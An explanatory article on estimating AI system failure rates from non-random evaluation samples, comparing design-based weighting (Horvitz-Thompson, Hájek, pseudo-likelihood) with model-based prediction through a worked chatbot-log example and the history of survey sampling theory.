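# Design-based and model-based estimation of AI failure rates under informative sampling

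## What are design-based and model-based estimates of a failure rate?

The failure rate of an AI system is the share of its interactions that end in a specified unwanted outcome, such as a fabricated citation or compliance with a dangerous request. Developers and outside evaluators can rarely inspect every interaction, so they examine a sample and infer the rate from it. Survey statistics has two main ways of making that inference. Design-based estimation uses the known probabilities with which interactions were selected for the sample. In model-based estimation, the analyst fits a statistical model to the observed outcomes and uses it to predict the outcomes of the unexamined interactions.

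The difference matters most when the sample is not a simple random draw. Samples of AI behaviour seldom are, because evaluators tend to test where they expect failures. Statisticians call selection informative when it is still related to the outcome after conditioning on the variables in the model. An analyst who treats such a sample as a simple random one can misstate the failure rate by a factor of ten or more.

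### Basic terms and a running example

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot failed in 100,000 conversations. The target population is the full set of inputs or interactions whose failure rate someone wants to know, here those 100,000 conversations. The frame is the list from which the evaluator can draw a sample, here the developer's log. This example assumes that the log contains the whole target population. If some users opted out of logging, their conversations would belong to the population but not to the frame. If the developer wanted the failure rate for next month's conversations, no frame would contain them yet.

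The estimand is the quantity that the analyst wants to estimate. De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, contrast the number of serious traffic accidents that occurred last year with the number one should expect in a year. A statistician can often use the same estimator for both, but the uncertainty differs because last year was only one outcome of the process that produces accidents. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, make a similar distinction for AI tests between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, the announcement of that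 work by its publisher, the US standards institute NIST. In the running example, the estimand is the share of failures among these particular 100,000 conversations.

A classifier, a program that marks suspicious conversations, flags 1,000 out of 100,000 conversations. The flagged group contains 200 failures and the remaining 99,000 conversations contain 99, so the true failure rate is 299 in 100,000, or 0.299%. The evaluator does not know this rate. She draws 500 conversations at random from each group and passes them to a grader, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. We assume the grader makes no mistakes.

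| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Failures among them | 200 | 99 |
| Conversations sampled | 500 | 500 |
| Expected failures in the sample | 100 | 0.5 |
| Inclusion probability | 1/2 | 1/198 |
| Sampling weight | 2 | 198 |

On average, the sample contains 100.5 failures in 1,000 conversations. Treating the sample's failure rate as the population's gives an estimate of 10.05%, about 34 times the true rate. The grader and the classifier both worked correctly. The error comes entirely from ignoring that half the sample came from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

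### Weighting the sample

The last two rows of the table provide the correction. A unit's inclusion probability is its chance of entering the sample under the selection rule, and its sampling weight is one divided by that probability. In *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* (2014), the statistician Ken Brewer explains weights intuitively by saying that a unit with a one-in-ten chance of selection represents itself and nine unsampled units like it. Each unflagged conversation in the sample therefore represents itself and 197 others.

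The Horvitz-Thompson estimator adds up the weighted outcomes and divides by the size of the population. Write *y* = 1 for a conversation that contains a failure and *y* = 0 for one that does not, *π* for the inclusion probability and *N* for the population size:

Horvitz-Thompson estimate = (1/*N*) × (sum of *y*/*π* over the sampled units)

With the expected counts, this gives 2 × 100 + 198 × 0.5 = 299 failures, or a rate of 0.299%. Narain proposed the estimator in 1951, and Horvitz and Thompson published it in 1952 (Rao and Fuller, 2018, *Sample Survey Theory and Methods*).

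The estimator is unbiased. Each unit in the population has an indicator that equals 1 if the lottery picks that unit and 0 otherwise. Over all the samples that the lottery could produce, the indicator averages *π*, so the indicator divided by *π* averages 1. Each unit's outcome is therefore multiplied by 1 on average in the sum, and the average estimate equals the true rate. This argument makes no assumptions about how failures arise or cluster. It does require that the evaluator know every sampled unit's inclusion probability and that no unit in the population have a probability of zero. If she had sampled only flagged conversations, no choice of weights could have accounted for the 99 failures in the other group.

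The estimate is right on average, but the evaluator draws only one sample, which must contain a whole number of failures. Suppose she finds exactly 100 failures among the flagged conversations. If she finds none among the unflagged ones, her estimate is 200 failures, or 0.200%. If she finds one, it is 398, or 0.398%, so a single conversation nearly doubles the estimate. About 61% of the possible samples contain no unflagged failure, about 30% contain one, and the rest contain two or more. The standard deviation of the estimate over all possible samples is 0.14 percentage points, nearly half the true rate, and the unflagged group accounts for about 99% of the variance. A simple random sample of 1,000 conversations would have given a somewhat larger standard deviation of 0.17 points.

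A close relative, the Hájek estimator, divides by the sum of the sampled weights instead of the population size:

Hájek estimate = (sum of *y*/*π*) / (sum of 1/*π*), both over the sampled units

In the running example the weights sum to 500 × 2 + 500 × 198 = 100,000, so the two estimators agree. They can differ when the number of sampled units is random. Suppose the evaluator's software selects each conversation independently, with the same inclusion probabilities, and happens to select 500 flagged and 520 unflagged conversations. The weights now sum to 103,960. With 100 flagged failures and one unflagged failure, Horvitz-Thompson still gives 0.398%, while Hájek gives 398/103,960, or 0.383%. The advantage of Hájek is clearer if every conversation is a failure, because Horvitz-Thompson then gives a failure rate of 103.96%, while Hájek gives 100%. *Reconciling design-based and model-based causal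 inferences for split-plot experiments* (2021) describes this sensitivity to adding a constant to every outcome as a main criticism of Horvitz-Thompson. Hájek is more stable but has a small bias, because it is a ratio of two random quantities. Under standard conditions it is still design-consistent, which means that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample and the population grow. *Design-based inference for generalized network experiments with stochastic interventions* (2023) shows this for experiments on networks.

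### Predicting the conversations nobody examined

A model-based analyst treats the outcomes of the 1,000 graded conversations as known and those of the other 99,000 as values to predict. Royall, in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, treats estimating a population mean as equivalent to predicting the mean of the values outside the sample. The analyst fits a model to the graded outcomes, uses it to predict the rest, and adds the predicted failures to those already counted.

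The estimate then depends on the model. If the analyst assumes that every conversation has the same probability of failure, the sample estimate of that probability is 10.05% on average. The model predicts about 9,950 further failures, and the estimate for the population is also 10.05%, the same as the naive estimate. If the analyst instead allows flagged and unflagged conversations to have different probabilities, the estimates from the expected sample are 20% for flagged conversations and 0.1% for unflagged ones. The model then predicts 100 failures among the 500 unsampled flagged conversations and 98.5 among the 98,500 unsampled unflagged ones. Adding the 100.5 failures in the sample gives an estimated total of 299.

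This matches the Horvitz-Thompson estimate because predicting and weighting are the same arithmetic when a model gives each group its own rate and nothing else. Roderick Little makes this point with a similar estimator in *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* (2022). The evaluator selected conversations using only the flag, so selection becomes ignorable once the model includes the flag. This means the analyst can leave the selection process out of the model without changing the inference.

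The approaches differ when data are scarce. The most likely sample has 100 flagged failures and no unflagged ones. The two-rate model, fitted to this sample in the simplest way, predicts no failures among the 98,500 unsampled unflagged conversations, which few people would believe. A Bayesian analyst can avoid this by giving each rate a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different values are before the data come in. A uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, gives an estimate of 0.397%. The Jeffreys prior, a common default that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, gives 0.299%, which matches the true rate only by luck. The same sample can therefore yield 0.200%, 0.299% or 0.397%, depending on an assumption about the unflagged rate that 500 conversations without a failure can do little to test. An analyst with better information, such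 as the classifier's numerical scores and a history of how failures rise with them, could build a better model, but that information would have to come from somewhere other than these 500 outcomes.

### What is random and what each approach guarantees

Both approaches attach a margin of error to the estimate, but the margin reflects a different source of randomness in each. In the design-based framework, as described in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026), the population is fixed and all the randomness comes from the sampling. A given conversation either contains a failure or does not, and chance affects only whether the evaluator sees it. In the model-based framework, the outcomes are random draws from a probability distribution. Bias and variance are then calculated by holding the sample fixed and considering how the outcomes could have varied, according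 to *Some History of Using Models in Survey Sampling* (Valliant, 2025).

Design-based estimation guarantees that an evaluator who follows the procedure will, over repeated large samples, err no more often than a limit she fixed in advance. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) founded the approach and introduced the confidence interval to English readers. Neyman required the guarantee to hold "whatever the unknown properties of the population", which makes it attractive to someone testing a system whose failures nobody understands well.

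The large-sample condition matters, and the running example fails it even with 1,000 graded conversations. When the evaluator finds no unflagged failure, the usual formula estimates the variance in the unflagged group as zero. With 100 flagged failures, her 95% interval then runs from 0.175% to 0.225% and misses the true rate. About 61% of samples contain no unflagged failure, so an interval that should miss the true rate 5% of the time misses it more than half the time. Exact methods for small counts fix this but give a much wider interval. The estimator is unbiased throughout, so unbiasedness alone doesn't make its intervals reliable.

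The guarantee also applies to the procedure, not to the particular sample drawn. Suppose the evaluator had drawn a simple random sample of 1,000 conversations and noticed that it contained 15 flagged ones instead of the expected 10. Samples of that kind produce an average estimate of about 0.40%. Other samples would have erred in the opposite direction, but that doesn't help an evaluator who can see which kind she has. Valliant calls this conditional bias, and it is one of the main reasons model-based statisticians give for rejecting purely design-based inference.

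A correct model supports statements about the sample actually drawn, can work with small samples, and does not require random selection. But the same model must hold for both sampled and unsampled units. *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice* (Rao, 2011) states this assumption as the absence of sample selection bias relative to the model. When the assumption fails, the margin of error does not reveal the failure. In the running example, the one-rate model produces a narrow 95% interval of roughly 8% to 12%, far from 0.299%.

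### The dispute between the two schools

Neyman was criticizing a survey by the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani, who had to preserve a sample of the 1921 census before the original sheets were lost. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample's averages on seven characteristics closely matched the national ones. Other characteristics often did not match, and the distributions matched worse than the averages. Neyman objected that the accuracy of such a sample depends on hypotheses that nobody can test without an extensive enquiry, which sampling is supposed to make unnecessary. He allowed that a purposive sample might still give excellent results, but only through intuition and luck. A test set assembled to resemble real usage on a few visible features has the same weakness.

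Arthur Bowley, who had done more than anyone to establish sampling in Britain, questioned Neyman's alternative. At the presentation he asked whether a confidence interval was "a confidence trick", since it does not give the probability that the true proportion lies within it. But Neyman's view prevailed. Brewer recalls that when he tried in 1966 to interest Morris Hansen, the dominant figure at the US Census Bureau, in population models, Hansen replied "We don't need models" and changed the subject.

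Basu's *The Circus Example* (1971) is the most famous attack on the design-based view. In it, a circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of his 50 elephants by weighing one. He proposes to weigh Sambo, who was of average weight three years earlier, and multiply by 50. His statistician insists on a lottery, so they agree on one that picks Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 with probability 1/4900. The lottery picks Sambo, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the herd's weight is 100/99 of Sambo's weight, barely more than a single elephant. If it had picked the huge Jumbo, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimator is unbiased over repeated draws, but every estimate it can produce is far from the herd's true weight.

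The story is a fair criticism, but it applies more narrowly than its fame suggests. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator does well when units with larger outcomes have larger inclusion probabilities, and the circus lottery does not meet that condition at all. In the running example, the group with more failures does have the higher inclusion probability. The Hájek estimator would also have given the owner the estimate he wanted, 50 times Sambo's weight, because the sampling weights cancel when the sample is a single elephant. Basu's underlying objection, that the sampler chooses the inclusion probabilities and they need not carry any information about the elephants, still stands.

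In 1970 Richard Royall developed that complaint into a programme, arguing that statisticians should choose samples and draw inferences using a prediction model, without relying on random selection. Under his simplest model, in which the outcome is proportional to a known measure of size, the best sample typically consisted of the largest units in the population. Such a sample can give badly wrong estimates if the proportion changes with size, and by 1973 Royall had withdrawn the recommendation in favour of balanced samples, whose averages on known characteristics match those of the population. Neyman's followers probably thought this resembled Gini and Galvani's method, though with better theory.

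Hansen, William Madow and Benjamin Tepping answered in 1983 with a simulation. They built a population that departed from the assumed model by too little for routine checks to detect, and drew stratified random samples from it (separate random samples from groups of units, as in the running example). Rao reports that with samples of 100, the model-based 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time, compared with 94.4% for intervals that used a model but relied on the design for their validity. A larger sample does not fix this, because the bias remains while the interval narrows around the wrong value.

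Brewer notes the obvious reply from Royall's side, that a balanced sample would have avoided the distortion. Little's more conciliatory reply, in the same year, was to use only models whose estimates are also design-consistent. In the disputed example, a model with a separate mean for each group meets this condition, as the two-rate model does for the flagged and unflagged conversations. Rao doubts that analysts can always find such a model for more complicated designs, and points to a widely used survey estimator for which there seems to be none.

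Little has since developed this into a position known as calibrated Bayes. The analyst makes the inference with a Bayesian model but chooses the model and the prior so that the results would also have good properties in repeated sampling. In practice, this means building the features of the sampling design into the model. Little is unimpressed by the argument that model-based inference must be wrong because all models are wrong, since a method that states no assumptions can still perform badly. Survey statisticians often trim extreme weights to reduce noise, but he considers this misguided when the weights reflect known population shares, as the weight of 198 does in the running example. In his view, the analyst should instead improve the unreliable estimate of the failure rate, which comes from 500 conversations with at most one failure. He seems right about the source of the problem, but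 improving the estimate means borrowing information from outside the unflagged sample, which raises Neyman's question about untestable hypotheses again.

Much of official statistics uses a compromise, the model-assisted approach. The analyst predicts the outcome for every unit in the population with a working model, then corrects the total of those predictions using the weighted prediction errors in the sample. The simplest version is the difference estimator. When the model predicts well, the errors are small and the estimate is more precise than weighting alone would make it. With a poor model, the estimate is less precise but remains design-consistent, so it should still be close to the true value in a large sample. Brewer, who wanted to use the design-based and model-based approaches together, thought a model indispensable in small samples and saw Horvitz-Thompson as protection against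 a failing model as samples grow. This protection depends on the evaluator fully controlling the random selection. De Waal and Scholtus observe that when some selected units do not respond, the same adjustments become model-based, because the choice of model can then determine how much bias remains.

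## When can an analyst ignore how a sample was selected?

A design-based analyst can never ignore selection, because the random draw of the sample is the only source of randomness in the inference. A model-based analyst can choose whether to include selection in the model. In the running example, both models left it out, but the two-rate model gave a sound estimate while the one-rate model was wrong by a factor of 34. Missing-data theory, which treats the outcomes of unsampled conversations as missing data, gives the conditions under which selection can be ignored.

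### Rubin's conditions

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can leave the cause of missing data out of the analysis. His framework multiplies two models. One, f_θ(*y*), describes the outcomes *y* of all units, with an unknown parameter θ such as the probability of failure. The other, g_φ(*m* | *y*), gives the probability of the pattern *m* of observed and missing units given those outcomes, with its own parameter φ. The analyst has only the pattern and the observed outcomes, so she adds up the joint probability over every value that the missing outcomes could have taken:

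Full likelihood = sum over possible missing outcomes of f_θ(*y*) × g_φ(*m* | *y*)

The data are missing at random if the pattern that occurred would have had the same probability whatever the missing outcomes were. In that case g_φ does not change from one term of the sum to the next, and the analyst can move it outside:

Full likelihood = g_φ(*m* | observed outcomes) × sum over possible missing outcomes of f_θ(*y*)

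The remaining sum is the likelihood an analyst would write down if they ignored selection. Since g_φ does not contain θ, it cancels from the likelihood ratio between any two values of θ.

Rubin also required the two parameters to be distinct. Every value of θ must be possible alongside every value of φ, and in a Bayesian analysis the two must be independent under the prior. Otherwise the selection could still provide information about θ. For example, if a developer set the share of conversations sent for grading in proportion to a failure rate it already knew, the number of graded conversations would be evidence about that rate.

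Both conditions hold for the evaluator in the running example. She takes 500 conversations at random from each group, so every such sample is equally likely, whatever the conversations contain. She wrote the selection rule herself, so there is no unknown φ. For someone who has the 1,000 outcomes but not the flags, the data are not missing at random, because a conversation's chance of going unsampled depends on its own unseen outcome. On average, a conversation that failed had a 33.6% chance of entering the sample, and one that did not fail had a 0.9% chance.

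### Why the kind of inference matters

These two conditions are enough for Bayesian inference and for direct-likelihood inference, which compares parameter values by how probable they make the data. For inferences that rest on repeated sampling, Rubin also required the observed data to be "observed at random", meaning that the probability of the pattern of missing data does not depend on the observed outcomes either. Even then, the inference generally refers only to repetitions with the same pattern.

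A Bayesian reasons from the one data set that occurred, while bias and confidence levels also depend on data sets that might have occurred. Suppose 20 conversations take place each day, each fails with probability 20%, and faulty software deletes each failed one from the log with probability 1/2. A separate counter records how many took place. One day nothing goes missing. If the log contains k failures, the probability of that is (1/2)^k, which depends on k but not on the failure rate θ. A Bayesian can therefore analyse the 20 conversations as an ordinary complete sample. But the log is rarely complete on days with many failures. Over all the days on which nothing goes missing, failures make up only 11.1% of the log on average, so the same analysis is badly biased in repeated sampling.

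Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that statisticians had used the term in two senses. Data are "realised" missing at random if the condition holds for the pattern and the observed values that occurred. They are "everywhere" missing at random if it holds for every pattern and every data set that could have occurred. Rubin defined the realised sense, but most later authors meant the everywhere sense, which is stronger, and several cited Rubin for it. Heitjan and Diggle disagreed in print over a complete data set much like the intact log above. Heitjan called it missing at random because nothing was missing. Diggle said it was not, because values could have gone missing for reasons related to their size.

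The proofs that Seaman and colleagues give lead to the following sufficient conditions:

| Kind of inference | Conditions for ignoring selection |
|---|---|
| Likelihood comparison within one data set | Realised missing at random; distinct parameters |
| Bayesian posterior from one data set | Realised missing at random; independent priors |
| Maximum-likelihood or Bayesian estimates, judged over repeated samples | Everywhere missing at random; distinct parameters or independent priors |
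| Any statistic, judged over repeated samples with the same pattern | Probability of the pattern unrelated to any of the data |

An analyst using maximum likelihood should calculate standard errors from the observed information, which is the curvature of the likelihood at the data in hand. The expected information, which averages that curvature over possible data sets, is safe only under the stronger condition that missingness is completely unrelated to the data. *Missing Data Assumptions* (2021), a review of the field, argues that Rubin's conditions for repeated-sampling inference can be weakened when the analyst measures precision with the observed information.

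These distinctions make no difference to the evaluator who has the flags. Her random selection within each group does not depend on the outcomes, so a model that conditions on the flag meets even the strictest condition. The distinctions matter when earlier results influence what the evaluator tests next.

### The sampler and the analyst

Alastair Scott gave the survey version of the condition in 1977. He required the selection *S* to be independent of the outcomes *Y* given the design variables *Z*, which are the facts about units that the sampler used to select them:

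*S* ⊥ *Y* | *Z*

When this condition holds, the probability of the sample given *Z* appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem and cancels. Any selection rule that uses only *Z* meets the condition, however elaborate the rule is. The condition fails when outcomes affect selection directly, for instance when an evaluator adds transcripts to a test set because they contain failures.

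But the condition refers to *Z* for the whole population, which the analyst may not have. Scott observed that simple random sampling is the only design an analyst can always ignore. With any other design, the analyst also needs the information the sampler used, and someone reanalysing the data years later may not be able to get it.

Sugden and Smith (1984), in *Ignorable and Informative Designs in Survey Sampling Inference*, base their theory on the difference between the sampler, who always knows *Z*, and the analyst, who has the sampled outcomes and some partial design information *D*. Their Condition 1 requires selection to be independent of *Z* given *D*, so if two populations look identical to the analyst, the sample she received must have been equally probable under both. If the condition fails, the selection of this particular sample is evidence about the parts of *Z* she cannot see,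 and an analysis that ignores selection discards that evidence. A design that the sampler can ignore may therefore be informative for the analyst.

They consider six cases of design information, one complete and five partial. To put these in terms of the running example, suppose the classifier gives each conversation a suspicion score, which is the design variable, and turns the scores into flags. Sugden and Smith call a summary like the flag a proxy design variable. Their stratified example has two ways of forming the groups. With a fixed cutoff, the classifier flags every conversation that scores above, say, 0.9, and the number of flagged conversations varies from log to log. With a fixed size, it flags the 1,000 highest scores, and the cutoff varies. Either way, the sampler then takes 500 conversations at random from each group. The analyst knows this procedure and the size of the log,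 but not necessarily which conversations had flags. Condition 1 then holds or fails as follows:

| Case | Design information the analyst has | Fixed cutoff | Fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | Every conversation's score | Holds | Holds |
| (ii) | Every flag, and the sampled conversations' scores | Holds | Holds |
| (iii) | Every flag | Holds | Holds |
| (iv) | The sampled conversations' flags and scores | Fails | Holds |
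| (v) | The sampled conversations' scores | Fails | Fails |
| (vi) | The sampled conversations' flags | Fails | Holds |

The pattern follows from the probability of a sample, which is one divided by the number of ways to choose 500 conversations from each group. This probability depends only on which conversations belong to which group and how large the groups are, both of which are known to an analyst who has the flag for every conversation.

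If the analyst has flags only for the sampled conversations (case vi), she needs to know the group sizes to estimate the overall failure rate. She knows them under the fixed-size rule. Under the fixed-cutoff rule, she knows that about 20% of flagged conversations and 0.1% of unflagged ones failed, but not how many conversations the classifier flagged. That number could be anywhere from 500 to 99,500, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere between 0.20% and 19.9%.

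Case (v) is less obvious, because scores seem more informative than flags. Under the fixed-size rule, the sampler took 500 conversations from the top 1,000 and 500 from the rest. The cutoff therefore lies between the 500th and 501st highest scores in the sample, and only 500 unsampled conversations are above it. An analyst who ignores selection instead assumes that unsampled conversations have scores like the sampled ones, half of them high, and predicts far too many failures.

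Some inferences remain valid when Condition 1 fails. In case (vi), the analyst can still compare the failure rates of flagged and unflagged conversations. Sugden and Smith prove that selection remains ignorable for the relation between outcomes and design variables if the sampled outcomes depend on *Z* only through the information about *Z* that the analyst has. Selection does not remain ignorable for predicting unsampled outcomes, which is necessary to estimate the failure rate of a whole log.

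They illustrate this with an example in which each unit's outcome is proportional to its size, plus some noise, and the sizes follow a gamma distribution. The analyst sees the size and outcome of only one unit, which the sampler may have picked at random, with probability proportional to size, or because it was the largest. The estimated ratio of outcome to size is the same in all three cases, but the estimated population total is not. For a population of two units and a gamma distribution with shape 2, their formulas imply that the unseen unit is on average twice the size of the sampled one if selection was random, the same size if selection was proportional to size, and half the size if the sampler took the larger unit.

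Randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for ignorability. Another of Sugden and Smith's examples is a study of the first *n* patients to arrive in a doctor's waiting room. The selection is not random, but Condition 1 holds if the analyst knows the order of arrival. The first 1,000 conversations of a month would be a similar sample. With balanced samples, which Royall came to favour, the analyst may also need to know how many other samples would have balanced the population equally well.

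When selection is ignorable, the selection rule adds no information beyond the model and the data, but the sample can still be poor. If failures become more common later in the month, the first 1,000 conversations contain no direct evidence of the increase, and the analyst has to use the model to extrapolate. A sampler who drew only unflagged conversations would also satisfy Scott's condition, because the flag alone determined which conversations could be sampled. The analyst could then ignore selection but would have no data on the flagged group, which contains two thirds of the failures.

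### How selection distorts a sample

Pfeffermann and Sverchkov, in *On Small Area Estimation under Informative Sampling*, describe the effect of selection by comparing two distributions of the outcome. The population distribution f_p(*y* | *x*) applies to all units with recorded characteristics *x*. The sample distribution f_s(*y* | *x*) applies to those that enter the sample. Bayes' theorem connects them:

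f_s(*y* | *x*) = Pr(in sample | *y*, *x*) × f_p(*y* | *x*) / Pr(in sample | *x*)

Among units with the same covariates *x*, the outcome has the same distribution in the sample as in the population when the chance of selection does not depend on the outcome. Otherwise, the sample over-represents outcomes that make selection more likely.

An analyst without the flags has no *x*. A failed conversation had a 0.336 chance of selection, failures make up 0.00299 of the log, and the overall chance of selection was 0.01. The formula gives 0.336 × 0.00299 / 0.01 = 0.1005, which is the failure rate she sees on average. For an analyst with the flags, *x* is the flag. A flagged conversation had a 1/2 chance of selection and an unflagged one had a 1/198 chance, whether or not it failed. The selection probabilities therefore cancel, and the sample and population distributions agree within each group, so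 the selection is ignorable for this analyst. Whether the same 1,000 conversations are an informative sample depends on whether the analyst has the flags.

The formula also gives the bias of an unweighted average. Write *π* for a unit's inclusion probability. Averaging *y* over the sample distribution, with no *x*, gives

Expected sample mean = mean of (*π* × *y*) / mean of *π*

where the means on the right are over the population. Subtracting the population mean of *y* leaves

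Bias = Cov(*π*, *y*) / mean of *π*

In the running example, the mean of *π* × *y* is (200 × 1/2 + 99 × 1/198) / 100,000 = 0.001005. The product of the separate means is 0.01 × 0.00299 = 0.0000299, so the covariance is 0.000975. Dividing by 0.01 gives a bias of 0.0975, or 9.75 percentage points, which is the gap between 10.05% and 0.299%.

Sample size does not appear in the formula. If the evaluator grades twice as many conversations from each group, the covariance and the mean inclusion probability both double, so the bias stays the same. The bias can also be negative. If she draws all 1,000 conversations from the unflagged group, her average estimate is 0.1%, a third of the true rate. The direction of the bias depends on whether the test set's compilers favored or avoided conversations likely to contain failures.

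Pfeffermann and Sverchkov also express the bias in terms of the covariance between outcomes and sampling weights among the sampled units alone. This gives the same 0.0975 in the running example. An analyst can therefore estimate the bias from the sample itself, but needs the weights as well as the outcomes to do so.

### What "informative" means

Statisticians agree on the general idea of informative selection but not on a definition. Bonnéry and Sedransk (2019), in *On the definition of an informative vs. an ignorable nuisance process*, collected the definitions in use and found that several conflict. Scott defined the term by whether the sample and the outcomes are independent. A 1977 textbook by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman defines it by whether the design depends on the outcomes. Bonnéry and Sedransk object that the book treats both as fixed numbers, which cannot be statistically dependent.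 Pfeffermann and his co-authors emphasize the consequence, a sample distribution that differs from the population's. Wayne Fuller's textbook defines it by whether inclusion probabilities depend on the outcome once the analyst has accounted for the design variables.

Bonnéry and Sedransk reject Fuller's version as too narrow, because selection can distort an inference even when every unit has the same inclusion probability. Suppose an evaluator picks 100 users at random and grades all ten of each user's conversations. Every conversation had the same chance of selection, so the covariance is zero and the average is unbiased. But if each user's conversations all succeed or all fail, the 1,000 outcomes contain only as much information as 100. An analyst without user identifiers would report a margin of error about a third as wide as it should be.

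Pfeffermann and Sverchkov describe a sampler who picks schools with probability proportional to their number of pupils, then tests the same number of pupils in each, so every pupil has the same chance of selection. If large schools tend to be in poor areas, however, the sampled schools differ systematically from the others, and using them to predict attainment at an unsampled school biases the estimate itself. A developer would have the same problem if it sampled its business customers by size and then predicted the failure rate for a small customer outside the sample.

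Bonnéry and Sedransk propose calling a process ignorable for a given type of inference if leaving it out leads to an equivalent inference, and informative otherwise. For evaluation data, it helps to treat both terms as also relative to what the analyst has recorded and included in her model. Selection can be related to the outcomes jointly as well as individually, so the sample of 100 users is informative for an analyst who does not know which conversations share a user.

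Seaman and colleagues point out that Rubin's definition of ignorability refers to the selection model the analyst assumes, whether or not that model is true. Under this definition, an analyst could make any selection ignorable by assuming that it was random. An evaluator needs to know whether selection is ignorable under the process that actually produced the sample.

### A laboratory and an outsider

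Sugden and Smith's two roles fit much of AI evaluation, where a laboratory draws and grades the sample and outsiders see only what it publishes. Suppose the laboratory reports that it graded 1,000 conversations and found 100 failures. An outsider would expect this result from a simple random sample of a log with a 10% failure rate, but also from the sample in the running example, where the log's failure rate is 0.299%. She cannot tell from the 1,000 outcomes alone which of the two produced them.

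According to Smith and Sugden (1988), in *Sampling and Assignment Mechanisms in Experiments, Surveys and Observational Studies*, ignorability depends on the approach to inference, the quantity of interest, the population model, the selection mechanism and the information available to the analyst. Of these, the laboratory can change only the outsider's information once it has drawn the sample.

It would not have to publish much. With the flags of the sampled conversations, the outsider could calculate a failure rate for each group, but without the group sizes the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.20% to 19.9%. If she also knew that the classifier flagged 1,000 conversations, she could estimate the overall rate, since she presumably knows the size of the log. The inclusion probabilities of the sampled conversations would work equally well, because 500 conversations sampled with a probability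 of 1/2 imply a group of 1,000. None of this would reveal the content of any conversation, so privacy is a weak reason for withholding it.

If the laboratory had instead sampled in proportion to each conversation's score, the inclusion probabilities of the sampled conversations would not satisfy Condition 1, because the probability of the sample also depends on the scores of the unsampled conversations. The outsider could still compute a Horvitz-Thompson estimate, which needs only the sampled conversations' inclusion probabilities and the population size. In this case, a design-based analyst needs less information than a model-based analyst who wants to ignore selection.

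All of this assumes that the laboratory followed the published rule. Smith and Sugden allow for hidden variables that affect selection but appear in nobody's records. The analyst can ignore these variables if they are unrelated to the outcomes after accounting for the recorded variables. Suppose the employee who drew the unflagged sample skipped conversations in languages she could not read. If failures are equally common in every language among unflagged conversations, selection is still ignorable given the flag. But if the skipped languages account for 30% of the unflagged conversations and 60 of the 99 failures among them, the weighted estimate would average 0.256% instead of 0.299%, and neither the laboratory nor the outsider would know about the error.

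## How do survey statisticians correct for informative selection?

An analyst who knows the selection probabilities can usually correct for informative selection by weighting the sampled outcomes, adding the information that determined selection to the model, or working out how the unsampled units differ from the sampled ones. Survey statisticians developed many of these corrections for small area estimation, which produces estimates for subgroups with few sampled units. Weighting alone is too noisy for such subgroups, so the analyst needs a model, but an informative sample can bias the model's estimates. An evaluator who wants a separate failure rate for each language or customer has the same problem, while the overall failure rate in the running example is easier to estimate.

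### Three estimates from one sample

The unweighted fit uses the one-rate model, which gives every conversation the same probability of failure, *p*. With the expected counts, the estimate of *p* is 10.05%, the sample's failure rate.

Pseudo-likelihood multiplies each sampled unit's contribution to the log-likelihood by its sampling weight *w*:

Pseudo-log-likelihood = sum over sampled units of *w* × log f(*y* | θ)

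Parker, Janicki and Holan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Overview of Unit-Level Modeling of Survey Data*, describe this sum as the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the log-likelihood for the whole population. To maximize it, the analyst sets its derivative to zero, which gives a weighted score equation. With a single failure probability, the equation and its solution are:

Sum of *w* × (*y* − *p*) = 0, so *p* = (sum of *w* × *y*) / (sum of *w*)

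This is the Hájek estimator, and with the expected counts it equals 299/100,000, or 0.299%. The same method works for richer models, such as a logistic regression of failure on conversation length. It needs outcomes, covariates and weights only for the sampled units. Under standard conditions, the estimates approach the correct parameters in large samples whether or not selection was informative.

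Pseudo-likelihood does not reduce the noise that the weights introduce, so a single unflagged failure still nearly doubles the estimate. It is also not a true likelihood, so a Bayesian analysis that uses it can misstate the uncertainty. The weights in the running example sum to 100,000. If the analyst enters them unchanged, the software treats the sample as 100,000 graded conversations and reports a standard deviation of about 0.017 percentage points, an eighth of the true 0.14. Analysts usually scale the weights to sum to the sample size instead, which here gives a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, slightly too large.

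The third estimate comes from the two-rate model, which has the flag as a covariate. The analyst averages its two fitted rates using each group's share of the log:

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.299%

Statisticians call this last step poststratification. An analyst who includes the flag but averages the predictions over the sample, where half the conversations are flagged, gets 10.05% again.

The second and third estimates depend on information that can easily go missing. Without the weights, pseudo-likelihood becomes the unweighted fit and gives 10.05%. Without the flag, the third model has only one rate to estimate and also gives 10.05%. In this example, the weights and the flags can replace each other, because an analyst can work out the groups and their sizes from the weights, or the weights from the flags and group sizes. An analyst who has lost both the weights and the flags cannot recover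 the true rate by any method.

Most real designs use more than one flag. Parker and colleagues note that analysts rarely know all the design variables or how the outcome depends on them, and that a model containing all of them may be too complicated to fit. These are good reasons to use weights even when the analyst would prefer to rely on a model.

### Languages as small areas

Suppose the evaluator also wants an estimate for each of 40 languages. Some languages have only a handful of conversations in the sample, so their direct estimates, which use only a language's own data, are unreliable. The standard reference on this problem is J.N.K. Rao and Isabel Molina's textbook *Small Area Estimation* (2015). A small area is any subgroup whose own sample is too small for a reliable direct estimate. It can be a language, customer, age group or conversation topic as well as a place.

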